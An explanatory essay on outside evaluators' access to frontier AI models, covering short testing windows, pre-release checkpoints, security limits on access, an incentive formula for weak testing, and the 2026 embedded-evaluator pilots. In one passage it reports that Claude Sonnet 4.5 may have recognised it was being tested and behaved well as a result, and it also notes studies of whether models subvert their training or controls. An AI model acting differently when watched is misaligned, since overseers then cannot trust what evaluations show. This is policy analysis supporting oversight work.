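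A former member of OpenAI's technical staff raised the same problem, telling the Financial Times that a company should not release a different model from the one it evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company also said that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Providing both is a sensible way around the conflict if evaluators do the slow work on the early version and then repeat the most informative tests on the last one. They still need enough time with the last one to notice a difference.

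### Evaluators who said their access fell short

In the clearest case, METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and expected "higher performance" with more elicitation effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR's scores were therefore a minimum estimate of what o3 could do.

Anthropic also gave outside testers little time. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo was unsure how to interpret the model's low rates of deception, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved well as a result. A longer test might not have settled this, but Charnock and colleagues suggest full internal reports and transcripts could help.

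In another evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. Giving such an assurance takes the developer almost no effort and reveals no secrets, but the evaluator has to take it on trust.

By September 2026, Apollo Research was making a broader complaint. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. This is compatible with the 2025 complaint that OpenAI should have tested the final model instead of an earlier one, because the two concern different decisions. Evaluators need the version a company will sell to decide whether it may release the model, but they need its most capable internal version, months before anyone has settled on a release candidate, to decide whether the company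 needs safeguards during development.

Developers can give outside evaluators access to their strongest models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

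METR took similar care when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see, so that readers could tell where they were relying on METR's judgement.

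### Why developers limit access, and what could make it safer

Some of the developers' reasons for limiting access are good. A helpful-only model would help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could still leak a fine-tuning dataset or a list of weaknesses in the classifiers, and attackers could use either. Commercial secrets are at risk too. Evaluators with grey-box access would see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, and researchers have used such probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

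The remaining disputes are about cost and delay. Task-specific fine-tuning needs custom datasets and outside experts. Providing secure access requires staff who may be busy with the release, and a four-week test can delay it.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. The evaluator can work through an interface that runs the tests and returns results while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can issue accounts that expire, limit each person's access to what their job requires, log every action, and have evaluators view the most sensitive documents on site. Non-disclosure agreements can cover trade secrets, and one employee can act as liaison to save time.

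These measures protect the weights better than they prevent misuse of the model's answers. Someone allowed to ask a helpful-only model about pathogens can memorise its answers, so vetting the evaluators matters at least as much as the software. Some privacy tools would let evaluators examine a model without seeing its confidential details, but they are still slow and awkward to use on models this large.

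Security concerns therefore justify putting conditions on evaluators' access more than they justify refusing it. The real obstacle to longer tests is the release date, and security is a particularly weak reason to keep them short, since an evaluator who can leak something in four weeks can probably leak it in one.

### Incentives to test weakly

A developer that tests harder pays for the test and may then discover that it has expensive duties. Suppose a stronger test costs *e* and has a chance *q* of putting the model over the threshold, where the duties cost *D*. If the developer skips it, there is a chance *r* that somebody later shows that such a model was over the threshold all along, and the developer then pays the duties plus a penalty *P*. The stronger test is the cheaper choice only if

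*e* + *q* × *D* < *q* × *r* × (*P* + *D*)

With invented figures of $2 million for the test, $100 million for the duties and a 30% chance of crossing the threshold, the result depends heavily on *r*, the chance of exposure. The penalty has to exceed about $970 million before the stronger test pays for itself if *r* is 10%, but only about $78 million if *r* is 60%. California's maximum penalty for breaking a published framework is $1 million. Evaluators with good access raise the chance of exposure, which can change the calculation more than a modest increase in fines would.

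Companies don't base their decisions on money alone, and a penalty can include lost customers or an order like the one that took Fable off the market. OpenAI rated its own model Critical and paid for a worst-case test of gpt-oss that no law required. The formula describes a pressure on developers that will be strongest for a company short of money or behind its rivals.

Competition adds to *D*, because a developer that stops to install safeguards may lose its lead. In April 2025, Adler proposed in *Clear-Eyed AI* a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that safety testing wouldn't put a company behind its competitors. If everyone has to wait, a careful developer loses less by using the time well. But a minimum period wouldn't make developers use the time well, and a company could spend four weeks testing a version that refuses harmful requests.

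Companies have a similar incentive to promise little. Only OpenAI had committed to task-specific fine-tuning, so it was the only company that critics could accuse of breaking such a commitment.

### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic pledged employee-level access first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication is reasonable for a working jailbreak but harder to justify for a finding that the company used a poor scaffold, because attackers gain little from knowing that.

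Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) and compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table gives the terms of three of the five agreements.

| Agreement | What the evaluators may examine | What they may publish |
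|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limited access, studying whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Public reports, including an account of the limits on the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | Its own report, on released models only, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |

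Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests. Its full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.

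Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge, but thought it worth having, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

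The arrangements do not settle who chooses how the model is set up to bring out its capabilities during testing. The OpenAI pilots that Apollo and Transluce describe examine alignment, meaning whether models deceive people or undermine controls, and do not test whether a model has crossed a threshold in hacking or biology. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

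METR is in a stronger position at Anthropic because people with employee-like access should be able to find out which version the company's staff tested, how many attempts they allowed and whether anyone left out a better result. But Anthropic's policy lets the company choose how to argue that a risk is low, so METR could criticise a weak test without being able to order a better one.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for OpenAI's Critical level, because its duties begin while every version of the model is still internal. If Transluce found that OpenAI had badly underestimated such a model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

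Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved, which it declined, and how that affected the conclusions. If evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities had the right to do the same, a developer could still withhold a fine-tuned version, but the public would know that an evaluator had asked for it.
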